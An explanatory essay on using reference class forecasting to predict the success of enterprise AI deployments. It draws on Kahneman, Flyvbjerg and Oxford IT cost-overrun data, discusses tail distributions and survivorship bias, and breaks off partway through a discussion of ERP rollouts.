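# Reference classes for forecasting how enterprise AI deployments succeed or fail

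## What a reference class is and what there is to forecast about an AI deployment

A reference class is a set of past cases whose recorded outcomes a forecaster uses to predict the outcome of a new case. Life insurers, for example, price policies by looking up how many people of a given age died within a year. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that ended in a particular way, and it means little unless the reader knows how many cases were counted and what kind they were.

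Forecasters disagree about which reference class fits enterprise AI deployments, meaning the introduction of AI systems into organisations' own work, from trial to routine use. Some treat them as IT projects. Others think the closest precedent is earlier automation or enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which run a firm's finance, stock, orders and staff records in one piece of software. Economists often compare AI to electricity, and some people think forecasts should rely only on AI's own short record.

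Suppose a manager at an insurance company has to tell the board how likely a proposed AI system for household claims is to work. The system would read each claim, check it against the policy and propose a payment. In this made-up example, the company has records of 60 software projects, of which 45 reached routine use. Twelve of the 60 automated some part of claims handling, and six of those twelve reached routine use. Three of the twelve used machine learning, and one of those three did. The manager could honestly report a success rate of 75%, 50% or 33%, depending on the group of projects chosen. The machine-learning projects look most like the proposal, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in three runs from about 1% to 91%, compared with roughly 62% to 85% for 45 in 60.

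### The inside view and the outside view

Most managers in this position would form an impression from the plan, the staff and the budget, without counting anything. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes singular information, such as the details of a plan, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. The result is the planning fallacy: scientists, writers and engineers underestimate how long their work will take despite having missed many deadlines, and sometimes even when they are penalized for underestimating.

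Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Suppose the claims system has ten independent possible causes of delay, each with a 5% chance. A planner who considers them one at a time will find each risk small, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

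In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes learning this from a project of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. The members privately estimated that a finished draft would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate was in that range, how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, the book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the near-perfect match with the expert's figures a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, while a plan may not even come close.

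Forecasting from the details of the plan is now called the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases is called the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) applied the distinction to organisations, where decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

Not every bad forecast comes from honest optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, a comment on a later article by Lovallo and Kahneman, objected that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. AI vendors and the executives responsible for a project have an obvious motive to do this. The outside view helps a forecaster who wants to be right, but one who wants approval can pick a flattering class as easily as write a flattering plan, so somebody without a stake in the project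 has to choose or check the class.

### The procedure

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the idea into a routine called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gave it three steps:

1. Choose a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to yield meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Collect the outcomes and lay out the whole distribution, extremes included.
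3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The British Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its class for roads held 172 completed projects. A promoter who accepted a 50% chance of overspending had to add 15% to the estimate, and one who accepted only a 20% chance had to add 32%. The method was first used in practice that October, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed a plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected to spend about £320 million, including allowances. Arup applied the rail class to the base cost of £255 million and estimated that the project needed £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. For IT projects, the department could offer only a range of 10% to 200% for the amount to add, which was not based on a distribution of past overruns.

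The third step leaves open how much the details of the case should count. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a rule for this in 1977. Start at the class average and move towards the expert's hunch in proportion to how well such hunches have predicted outcomes before:

forecast = m + ρ(x − m)

Here m is the class average, x is the hunch, and ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so ρ is about 0.6 and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

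The version of the rule that Lovallo and Kahneman wrote for managers in 2003 applies the weight backwards. In their film example, as reprinted in the online course chapter *The outside view*, the hunch is $95 million, the class average is $40 million and ρ is 0.6. The 2003 version moves the forecast 60% of the way from the hunch to the average, which gives $62 million. The 1977 rule starts at the average and moves 60% of the way to the hunch, which gives $73 million. Under the 2003 version, a studio with perfect foresight (ρ = 1) would have to ignore its own forecast and predict the class average.

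The difference matters for AI because few companies have a long record of comparing their predictions about AI systems with what happened, so ρ is hard to know. A cautious manager would assume a low ρ, stay close to the class average, and so depend even more on having picked the right class.

### The reference class problem

The procedure has no rule for choosing the reference class. Philosophers have worried about this problem since the nineteenth century, when the English logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who might move to Madeira. In his example, living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both classes, so they give conflicting forecasts for him. Figures for Englishmen with tuberculosis would help, but his age and occupation matter too, and narrowing the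 class by each relevant trait soon leaves only Smith in it.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't fully settle which class to use. In the insurer's records, the narrowest class had the least reliable statistics. There also isn't always a narrowest class. For example, "claims systems at this company" and "machine-learning systems at all insurers" overlap, but neither contains the other.

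Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem is not limited to frequency accounts of probability. The other main accounts, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief, have their own versions of it. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argued in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Such tools would be some help to a regulator forecasting thousands of deployments, but very little to a company forecasting one.

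The rest is judgement, and the early papers give two useful pieces of advice about it. The first is to forecast a quantity that is easier to compare across fields. Kahneman and Tversky noted that development costs in different industries are hard to compare, but the percentage by which costs exceed the budget depends on how realistic planners are, which varies less from field to field. The second is to ask what drives the outcome. Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a chemical company planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology. Other chemical plants with new processes may be better predictors than existing olefin plants, the obvious class, because the newness may matter more than the product. By that reasoning, the claims system could have more in common with a hospital's first attempt at automated record-reading than with the insurer's last claims database.

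### Whether a new technology has precedents

The manager might reply that nobody has done this before, so no class exists. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions have no reference class, including the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Flyvbjerg has since been less willing to accept this.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher. For each of the 59 projects rated 7 or more, the researchers found an earlier, similar project in the same organisation or industry among 6,219 others. One manager had given a 10 to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse package that the company was already running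 at nearly 1,000 other sites.

The precedents are more persuasive than the regression. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024), the working paper behind the article, has cost data for only 167 of the projects, and the 95% interval around the 5 points runs from 1.1 to 8.7. It reports no significant link between the ratings and either delay or benefits, though it has benefit figures for just 38 projects. It puts the risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) at 37% for a project with a rating of 10, but its published coefficients give a figure nearer 30%.

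The larger problem is that managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, when those whose projects had gone far over budget had good reason to remember them as one of a kind. According to the working paper, the analysis cannot statistically rule this out, but this explanation is less likely because the ratings also tracked features such as unknowns in the design. The wording in the later *Harvard Business Review* article is stronger: "the uniqueness bias was the cause of the overruns". Two authors, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Flyvbjerg founded Oxford Global Projects, which prepares reference class forecasts for clients, and Budzier is its chief executive, according to the Project Management Institute (PMI, 2026).

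The finding that the 59 projects had precedents still stands, but having a precedent is an easy standard to meet. The researchers judged similarity themselves, from descriptions of scope, and every project in the sample had finished by 2014. A precedent also need not be a good guide. The Czech manager could have learned a great deal from the other sites, but a company installing its first AI claims system can find many earlier claims systems and still not know whether their failure rate applies to its own.

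A Swedish official found a way to use a reference class that he knew was wrong. In 2004 he had to decide how much to charge the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors over decades and storing the waste for centuries. No country had yet carried out such a programme as planned, and when he asked Flyvbjerg for help, Flyvbjerg at first said he had nothing to offer. The official noticed that consultants had estimated a lower cost risk for the programme than Flyvbjerg had published for roads, bridges and railways. This made no sense to him, because people have been building those for centuries. He proposed using the transport data as a floor, assuming the true risk was higher, and correcting the payments as experience came in. The government made this national policy.

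Riksgälden, the Swedish National Debt Office, later reviewed cost estimates by SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, in *Granskning av SKB:s osäkerhetsanalys* (2023). Earlier official reviews had relied mainly on large infrastructure projects such as roads and railways. The office now used a closer reference class of nuclear projects and concluded that SKB had understated its risks for years. In 2022, SKB expected a total cost of 221 billion kronor. Its own 2007 analysis had put the chance of exceeding that amount at 0.2%. Much of the increase came from a longer planned life for the reactors, but even the 2016 analysis, which assumed the same lifetime, put the chance at only 14%. The final cost won't be known for decades, and Oxford Global Projects helped to prepare the nuclear class, so this supports the direction of the official's guess but doesn't prove its size.

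To use past cases as a floor, a forecaster needs only an argument that the new case is riskier. For AI, the past cases would be ordinary IT projects, which already carry more cost risk than 22 other project types, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) found in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*. It is less clear that the argument holds for AI than it was in Sweden. An AI system's mistakes are harder to anticipate than those of conventional software, but a firm that rents a model by the month may be risking far less money than one that replaces its accounting system.

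### What it means for a deployment to work

The board asked whether the claims system would work, which could refer to several outcomes. The project might keep to its budget and timetable. The system might get from pilot (a limited trial) to production (routine use on real claims). Staff might still be using it two years later. The system might raise profit, or the number of claims each handler settles. It might also harm people outside the company, for instance by refusing valid claims from customers who write poor English.

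A deployment can easily do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. A system can arrive late and over budget and then stay in use for twenty years. It can also run on time and satisfy the finance department but treat claimants unfairly, and the project file will not record the unfairness. Abandonment, which means stopping a project before or after production, is a separate outcome, and not always a bad one. A company that ends a weak pilot after six weeks has spent its money well.

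The unit being counted matters as much as the outcome. Suppose that each pilot has a 20% chance of reaching production, independently of the others, and that each firm runs ten. Then 80% of pilots fail, but 89% of firms (1 − 0.8¹⁰) get at least one system into production, so the same data could support opposite headlines. A project may also contain several pilots, and a firm several projects. An economy can gain from a technology even if most of the firms that try it lose money.

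### Five tests for a candidate class

A reference class for forecasting an AI deployment should pass five tests, and a class can be useful for one question but not for another.

1. It records the same outcome. Data on cost overruns cannot supply the chance that staff will still use a system in two years' time.

2. It counts the same unit. A failure rate per pilot is the wrong figure for a board that wants to know about the firm's whole programme.

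3. Its cases fail for the same causes. If AI deployments mostly founder on messy data and unwilling staff, older software is a good guide to them. If they founder on errors peculiar to the models, it is a poor one.

4. Its list of cases is complete. When failures drop out of the record and only the survivors remain, the base rate flatters everyone (survivorship bias). Even the 219 projects in the uniqueness study were all completed ones, so they hold no information about abandonment. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), called finding projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the method. The lawyer Michael Bywell, in SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017), could find no shared data set for IT at all, and doubted that even large organisations would always have the ten or so similar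 projects that make up a class.

5. Its base rate is stable over time. Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts for transport projects had become no more accurate in 70 years, which is why a railway from the 1970s can still inform a budget today. An AI pilot that failed because the model of the day could not read a handwritten form is weaker evidence about a pilot with its successor.

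## The view that an AI deployment is an IT project

The insurer would buy and install its claims system much as it does other software, and only the model would be new. The IT department would write the specification, procurement would negotiate the contract, and engineers would spend most of their time connecting the system to the policy database, the document store and the payments software. If the project stalls, the cause may well be familiar to IT managers, such as customer records that don't match, a payments system that rejects the output, or a sponsoring executive who has left the company.

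In *How to identify risky IT projects*, Magne Jørgensen, who studies software estimation at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, lists warning signs drawn from research on software projects. They include work unlike anything the organisation has done before, many interfaces to other systems, many stakeholders, heavy changes to existing work processes, and a client with little competence in the field. Most of these would apply to the claims system, and none is specific to AI. Jørgensen also warns about choosing suppliers on price. In one of his studies, 20 developers estimated and then completed the same five tasks, and the lower the estimate a client would have selected, the higher the risk of an overrun. A firm that picks the cheapest of five AI vendors should likewise expect a higher risk of an overrun.

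Even if the model lacks a good precedent, the rest of the project has plenty. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise managers who can't find a comparable project to break theirs into components and look for precedents for those. Building the claims system involves data cleaning, integration, access control, staff training and a model, and firms have done most of that work thousands of times. Researchers also have cost records for thousands of IT projects but no comparable public record for AI deployments yet.

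### Cost records from 5,392 projects

The fullest of these records come from researchers at the University of Oxford and their collaborators. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. The researchers used freedom of information requests to get data on 2,653 projects from 104 US federal agencies. The other 2,739 came from 29 organisations. Some of these were software vendors or consultancies that supplied records of their clients' projects, so 872 firms appear in the data.

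The researchers had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. They divided actual cost by estimated cost to get the overrun ratio, so a ratio of 1.0 means on budget. The median was 1.0, and 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget. The mean was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%. It was much higher than the median because a few projects had very large overruns. The highest ratio, about 280, came from a small workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the sample's total spending.

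Overruns showed no significant trend from 2002 to 2014, even though programming languages, hardware and management fashions all changed a good deal. A base rate should be stable, and this is some reason to think that the next change of technology won't transform the distribution of overruns either. However, the data end eight years before ChatGPT's release.

The mean ratio was 1.4 for private projects and 2.1 for public ones. It was 1.3 for ERP projects and 2.2 for supply-chain projects. A few extreme cases can move any of these means, which is a problem for an insurer who wants to use the private figure. When the researchers compared the tails of the distributions, they found no significant differences by project type, size, duration or data source.

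An earlier Oxford study, *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), found a similar pattern in larger projects. It covered 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average budget of $130 million. The median cost overrun was zero, and the typical project took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%.

These distributions are very different from the bell curve that many risk models assume. *Double Whammy* (2013), a working paper from the same research, reports a mean cost overrun of 26.7% and a standard deviation of 82 percentage points. If overruns followed a normal distribution with those values, about 6% of projects would have negative costs.

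### How often a budget doubles, or worse

The 2022 study describes large overruns with a power law. Under a power law, every time the overrun ratio is multiplied by a given factor, the number of projects beyond it falls by a fixed proportion. The formula is:

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α), for x > x₀

Here x is the overrun ratio, x₀ is the point where the power law begins, and α sets how quickly large overruns become rare, with a lower α meaning a fatter tail. The researchers used the fitting method recommended in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which tries each possible starting point and keeps the one where the curve is closest to the data. This gave x₀ = 2.0 and α = 2.3.

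The formula gives a density, which is not yet a probability. To get the chance that a project already past twice its budget will go past some higher ratio x, one adds up the density beyond x:

P(ratio > x) = (x / 2)^(−1.3)

Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) more than doubled their budgets. By the formula, 2^(−1.3), or about 41%, of those 495 exceeded four times their budgets, which is about 4.3% of all projects. For ten times the budget, the share is 5^(−1.3), or about 12%, which is about 1.3% of all projects. The real share above ten times was somewhat higher, because the data there lie above the fitted curve.

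The original paper said that 26.5% of the observations were in the tail, which a reader could easily take to mean 26.5% of all projects. *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that the figure is 495 divided by the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Applying 26.5% to all projects would put the chance of a tenfold overrun at 3.3% instead of 1.3%.

The tail also explains why the mean is so far above the median. On the fitted curve, projects that more than double their budgets cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. They are 10.6% of projects, so they contribute 0.92 of the overall mean of 1.8, or about half. The other projects cost almost exactly their estimates on average. Jørgensen's slides show a similar concentration in a typical set of software projects, where the worst tenth of overruns made up half of the total overrun and the worst fifth 80%.

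Suppose the insurer budgets $1 million for its claims project. If the project belongs in this class, it has about a 60% chance of staying within budget, an 11% chance of passing $2 million, and a 4% chance of passing $4 million. To have a 90% chance of covering the full cost, the board would need to set aside about $2.1 million. Few boards would do that for a project that will most likely stay within budget, which is partly why extreme overruns do so much damage.

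### Whether the average exists

Percival, who writes a newsletter on organisational change, summarised the detailed figures from the Oxford group's 2025 comparison of IT with 22 other project types. The data covered 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. About 41% of the IT projects went over budget, against 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games. About 18% of IT projects went over by more than 50%, which is near the middle of the range across project types. Among that 18%, the average overrun was 453%, higher than for any other type.

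IT had a tail exponent of 0.92 and was the only project type with an exponent of 1 or less, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues interpret as an infinite mean and variance. The 2022 exponent was 2.3, so a reader comparing the two numbers would think that the tail had become much fatter in three years.

Most of that gap comes from notation. The 2022 figure describes the density, while the 2025 figure describes the survival function, which gives the chance that a ratio exceeds a certain value. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that a density with exponent α has a survival function with exponent α − 1. The 2022 figure of 2.3 therefore becomes 1.3, to be compared with 0.92 for 2025.

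The remaining difference is smaller, but it determines whether the average overrun is finite. A power-law tail has a finite mean only if its survival exponent is above 1, which is true of the 2022 estimate but not the 2025 one.

The table shows how much this matters for individual projects. Every row assumes that 10.6% of projects more than double their budgets, but each uses a different tail beyond that point. The lognormal row is a thinner-tailed alternative centred on the budget.

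| Shape of the tail | Over 2× budget | Over 4× | Over 10× | Over 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10.6% | 0.6% | 0.002% | almost never |
| Power law, survival exponent 1.3 (2022) | 10.6% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Power law, survival exponent 0.92 (2025) | 10.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

The two power laws give fairly similar odds up to about four times the budget, but they diverge beyond that and imply completely different averages. According to the 2022 paper, the largest overrun in a sample grows roughly as the number of projects to the power 0.77, so doubling the number of projects raises the expected maximum by about 70%. With the 2025 exponent, the power would be about 1.09, so the largest overrun would grow faster than the number of projects, and the average would keep rising as more projects were added.

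No company can spend an infinite amount, so the infinite mean can't be literally true. The 2022 paper is also inconsistent about it. It first concludes that the mean is finite, because the density exponent is above 2, but later says that the average overrun for IT projects "does not exist", because the exponent falls below 2 when the curve is fitted from any starting point between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget. Whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and fewer than 30 projects lie beyond 18.8 times the budget. The 2025 estimate is probably not an independent check, since the same group produced it from a similar number of IT projects.

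A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by using percentiles instead of averages, because the 90th percentile of cost is about twice the budget whichever exponent is right.

### The lognormal rival

Other researchers have described software overruns with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the overrun ratio follows a bell curve. This distribution is skewed to the right, but extreme overruns are much rarer than under a power law. Little (2006) found this pattern in the durations of 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company. On average, the projects took about twice as long as planned.

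Bernhardsson (2019) suggests a simple reason for the pattern in *Why software projects take longer than you think*. A task can't take less than zero time but can overrun by any amount, so early finishes don't make up for late ones. If developers estimate the median correctly and the logarithm of actual over estimated time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean task takes 1.65 times its estimate and one in a hundred takes more than ten times. In the public data set of software tasks he used to test this, the median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.81, nearly the same as in the Oxford data.

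But the plain lognormal didn't quite fit. Bernhardsson got a better fit by letting the uncertainty vary from task to task, which fattens the tail. The fitted curve becomes unreliable far past the data. It implies that one task in 10,000 takes at least 55 million times as long as planned, and that the mean is infinite. He suggests, a little loosely, that these tasks turn out to be impossible. He also questions whether his one data set represents software development in general.

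The Oxford researchers tested both a power law and a lognormal. The power law passed two goodness-of-fit tests (p = 0.18 and 0.27), the lognormal failed both (p = 0.02 and 0.03), and a head-to-head comparison favoured the power law. This is good evidence against thin tails but weaker evidence for one exact shape, because their best lognormal applied only to ratios above 10 and its parameters varied widely when they resampled the data. Clauset and colleagues warn that researchers can usually say only that their data are consistent with a power law.

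For AI, it may be more useful to ask what causes the extreme overruns. The 2022 paper proposes that they come from dependencies between components. The researchers simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each. About half the components had no dependencies, a few dozen had several, one had 25, and one had 75. In every project, one random component overran, and the overrun spread to everything that depended on it. The resulting overruns roughly followed a power law.

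The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it operates in real projects. The power law began at about 29 times the budget in the simulated projects, but at 2 times the budget in the real ones. The fit had a p-value of 0.07, which the paper counts as a pass, but the method of Clauset and colleagues rejects a power law unless the p-value is above 0.1. The researchers say they have not tested the mechanism on real projects.

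If they are right anyway, the risk of an AI project depends heavily on how many other systems it touches. A claims system that reads from four databases and triggers payments would be among the high-risk projects in the class, unlike a tool that summarises documents for staff to check.

### Which IT projects are the closest

A forecaster could try to narrow the class to the IT projects that most resemble AI work. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector data, 41% of data-management projects and about a quarter of standard-software projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of all projects. Since many AI deployments combine a bought-in model with a lot of data work, this would place them among the riskier IT projects.

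The later papers don't support such a simple conclusion. ERP systems, which are usually standard packages, had the lowest mean overrun of any type in the 2022 data. The 2025 paper suggests that custom-built work drives extreme risk and that modular work reduces it, which is hard to reconcile with standard software being riskier. The evidence on duration also conflicts. The 2012 study associated each extra year with 4.2 more percentage points of average cost risk, but the 2022 study found no significant difference between short and long projects. The overall distribution is a safer guide than the results for any of these subgroups.

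### What the records leave out

The most serious gap in the 2022 data is that they include no terminated projects, because, the researchers explain, organisations rarely keep final figures for projects they stop. Forecasters can therefore use the data to estimate the chance of overspending on a completed project, but not the chance that a project will be abandoned. Nor can they use the data to test the often-quoted claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

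The overrun data leave out abandoned projects. In 1996 Britain's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits. They abandoned the project in May 1999 with the software unfinished. The last forecast put it three years late and 30% over budget. A 30% overrun is moderate by the standards of the data, which would not have included this project.

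The number of missing projects could be large. Jørgensen estimates that 10% to 20% of IT projects are never completed or bring clients little or no benefit. If one project in ten was cancelled, a sample of 4,677 completed projects would be missing about 520 others, more than the 495 that doubled their budgets.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including the cancelled projects would make the record look worse. They are surely right about value for money but may be wrong about cost. A project that managers stop after spending a third of the budget has an overrun ratio of 0.33, and adding many such projects would lower the average. This matters more for AI than for older software because firms expect to start many pilots and stop most of them cheaply.

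The companies in the sample also volunteered. Of the 367 firms the researchers approached, 29 (8%) agreed to share data, and the researchers kept only those that formally tracked estimated and actual performance. They note that firms with good records and a willingness to share them probably run better projects than the rest, so true overruns may be worse. The federal half of the sample has less of this problem because US law requires agencies to report their IT spending. Public projects overran more on average, but there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from government and how much from the selection of firms.

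Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60% to 80% of projects overran on effort or schedule, whereas 40% of projects in the Oxford data went over on cost. The average overrun in their review was 30% to 40%, well below the 89% in the consultancy Standish Group's CHAOS report.

Project size may be part of the explanation. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found in *How We Predict Time Usage* (2018) that people estimate small software tasks without bias, but that projects of at least 100 work hours overran by a median of about 20%. Size can't explain everything, because the median project in the 2022 data had a budget of $700,000. Some projects may also come in on budget because somebody cut them. In the 2012 study, half of the public-sector projects had lost an average of 75% of their budgets during the previous four years. A project that loses most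 of its money and delivers a fraction of its scope can look like an underrun.

People mean different things by an estimate. When Jørgensen asked software developers what they had meant by the estimates they had just given, 37% said the effort needed if almost nothing went wrong, 27% said the most likely effort, and only 5% said a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. The 2022 study measured overruns against the final business case, which was usually a "most likely" figure with a contingency of no more than 15%. An AI team that quotes a best case will therefore overrun more often than the Oxford base rate implies, even if the work goes just as well.

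Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that people are more likely to start projects when they are too optimistic about them, so any list of completed projects over-represents optimistic estimates. A claims system that has reached the board has already been through the same selection, so its manager should want to forecast from a reference class with the same bias.

### Renting a model instead of building a system

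The overrun ratio measures the cost of delivering a project. The 2022 data exclude maintenance, operations and later reinvestment. They also don't measure benefits, which may arrive only after launch for ERP systems. Delivery cost was a natural measure for custom software in the 2000s, but many AI systems have a small upfront budget and running costs that depend on use, so the ratio may leave out the largest part of their cost.

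In an invented example, integrating the claims system costs $300,000, and the insurer plans to run 200,000 claims a year through a rented model at 50 cents each, or $100,000 a year, for a five-year total of $800,000. The integration finishes on budget, with an overrun ratio of 1.0. Then the handlers start attaching all of a customer's correspondence and rerunning any claim that looks doubtful, which raises the cost per claim to $2. The five-year total is now $2.3 million, nearly three times the plan, but the project would still go into the Oxford database as a success.

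It isn't clear whether running costs have a fat tail like project costs. The tail might be thinner because the bill arrives every month and the firm can cap spending or switch the model off. But the bill grows with use, so a popular deployment can cost more than one that staff ignore, and the supplier can change its prices. The Oxford data can't answer this because the projects ended by 2014 and the researchers didn't collect running costs.

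Cost ratios can mislead when budgets are small. An AI pilot estimated at $5,000 that ends up costing $50,000 has a ratio of ten, which puts it in about the worst 2% of the class, but the extra $45,000 would matter little to a large insurer. The project with the highest ratio in the Oxford data was also tiny. For pilots, it makes more sense to forecast the dollars at risk than to multiply a small estimate by a ratio from much bigger projects.

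The claims system has both kinds of cost, and the manager could forecast them separately. The Oxford distribution suits the $300,000 of integration work, which has a fixed budget and many connections to old systems. Multiplying a range of claim volumes by a range of prices would be more informative about the running cost than any record of past projects. An off-the-shelf assistant rented by the seat may involve very little project work. The firm knows the bill in advance, and its main financial risk is paying for unused seats, which an overrun ratio does not measure.

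## The view that an AI deployment is like an ERP rollout

The insurer's claims system would change how people work, and that change costs more than the integration and the monthly bill. If software proposes each payment, claims handlers become reviewers, managers have to decide who may overrule it, and the fraud team has to examine cases at a different stage. Thousands of firms made similar changes from the 1990s onwards, when they bought ERP systems and rebuilt their procedures around them.

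Before ERP, most large firms ran separate software for orders, stock, production and accounts. In an ERP system, an order typed in by a salesperson could change the production plan and generate an invoice, so every department had to handle orders in the same way. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) puts the total cost of a typical installation at about $15 million, with about 16% going on software licences and 60% on consultants. On average, installation took 21 months and benefits began to appear after 31 months. When the rubbish-collection company Allied Waste abandoned its SAP system, its chief executive complained that SAP expected customers to change their business to suit the software.

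Many researchers think AI has the same requirement. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) describes a seat bracket that General Motors designed with AI. The bracket was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original, but it never went into production, because GM's supply chain was set up for stamped steel and couldn't handle the shape. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey in which the companies reporting the largest effect of AI on profits were 2.8 times more likely than the others to have fundamentally redesigned their workflows.

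The survey can't show that redesign caused the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both. Both writers are also consultants, who benefit if companies believe they need help reorganising. But economists reached a similar conclusion about computers long before there was a market for AI consulting. According to AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, firms that combined IT with decentralised work practices were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off.

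If AI deployments succeed or fail for the same reasons, the ERP record is a better guide than IT projects in general.

### What the ERP failure rates count

A manager who looks up that record will find alarming percentages, each counting a different outcome. Concord ERP's *Why ERP Implementations Fail* (2026), a vendor's blog post, attributes to the consultancy Panorama a finding that 73% of ERP projects in discrete manufacturing (the making of separate items, such as cars) fail to meet their objectives, with overruns averaging 215%. That equals an overrun ratio of 3.15, whereas the Oxford researchers found a mean of 1.3 for ERP projects. The post also reports that half of ERP implementations fail at the first attempt, about 30% finish on time and on budget, and 41% of enterprises get less than half the benefits they expected.

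The best-known forecast comes from the research firm Gartner, whose *Enterprise Resource Planning to Optimize Operations* expects over 70% of recent ERP projects to fall short, by 2027, of at least some of what their original business case promised, and up to 25% of that group to fail catastrophically. By that definition, a system that delivers 95% of the promised savings counts as a failure. Catastrophic failures would make up as much as about 18% of all projects (25% of 70%), a figure people seldom quote.

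The 70% figure is a prediction, not a count of past cases. TechTarget's *Why ERP initiatives struggle to deliver business value* dates the prediction to 2024 and notes that comprehensive data on ERP outcomes are limited. Torii's *What IT Leaders Must Do to Avoid Disappointing ERP Initiatives* gives Gartner's reasons for the prediction, including the many large ERP projects that have failed and the difficulty of attracting talented staff to such work. A count of past failures would be a good basis for a forecast, but Gartner says it keeps no benchmarking data on ERP implementations because their circumstances vary too much for a meaningful sample.

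Other Gartner figures are based on other definitions. Buschek (2025), in *Crafting a Vision for ERP Success*, reports that more than 80% of ERP initiatives in midsize companies are not meeting the expectations of executives or end-users. This figure measures disappointment, so it depends on what people expected. Some figures no longer have a definition. The trade site ERP Research says in *Why do ERP projects fail* that blogs repeat such percentages until nobody can find the source, and that it deleted one from its own page for this reason.

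Most of these rates compare results with a plan, so a high rate of missed goals may be due as much to optimistic business cases as to the software. None of them measures how likely a firm is to abandon its system or be worse off for having bought it.

### What happened to the firms that adopted ERP

Academic researchers used company accounts and share prices instead of business cases. Hitt and colleagues matched SAP's American licence records for 1986 to 1998 with the accounts of listed companies. The roughly 350 adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other listed firms, after controlling for industry and year. Investors valued them about 13% more highly relative to their assets, but the gap was under 3% among large firms when the researchers also controlled for spending on computers.

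Adopters might have been better companies before they adopted ERP, so the researchers compared them with themselves over time. Productivity, measured by value added, rose by 3.6% during the rollout and fell by 4.7% on completion, leaving it about 1.1% below its starting level. None of these changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. Sales per employee and stock turnover rose during the rollout and again on completion, so even the direction of the later change depends on the measure. The data contained few observations after completion, and the researchers wrote that reverse causality "remains a significant concern".

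Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, used records of when 623 listed US firms bought software from one large vendor between 1998 and 2005, and when each system went live. If good firms are simply more likely to buy ERP, their results should already be better at the time of purchase. If ERP helps, the improvement should appear only when people start using it.

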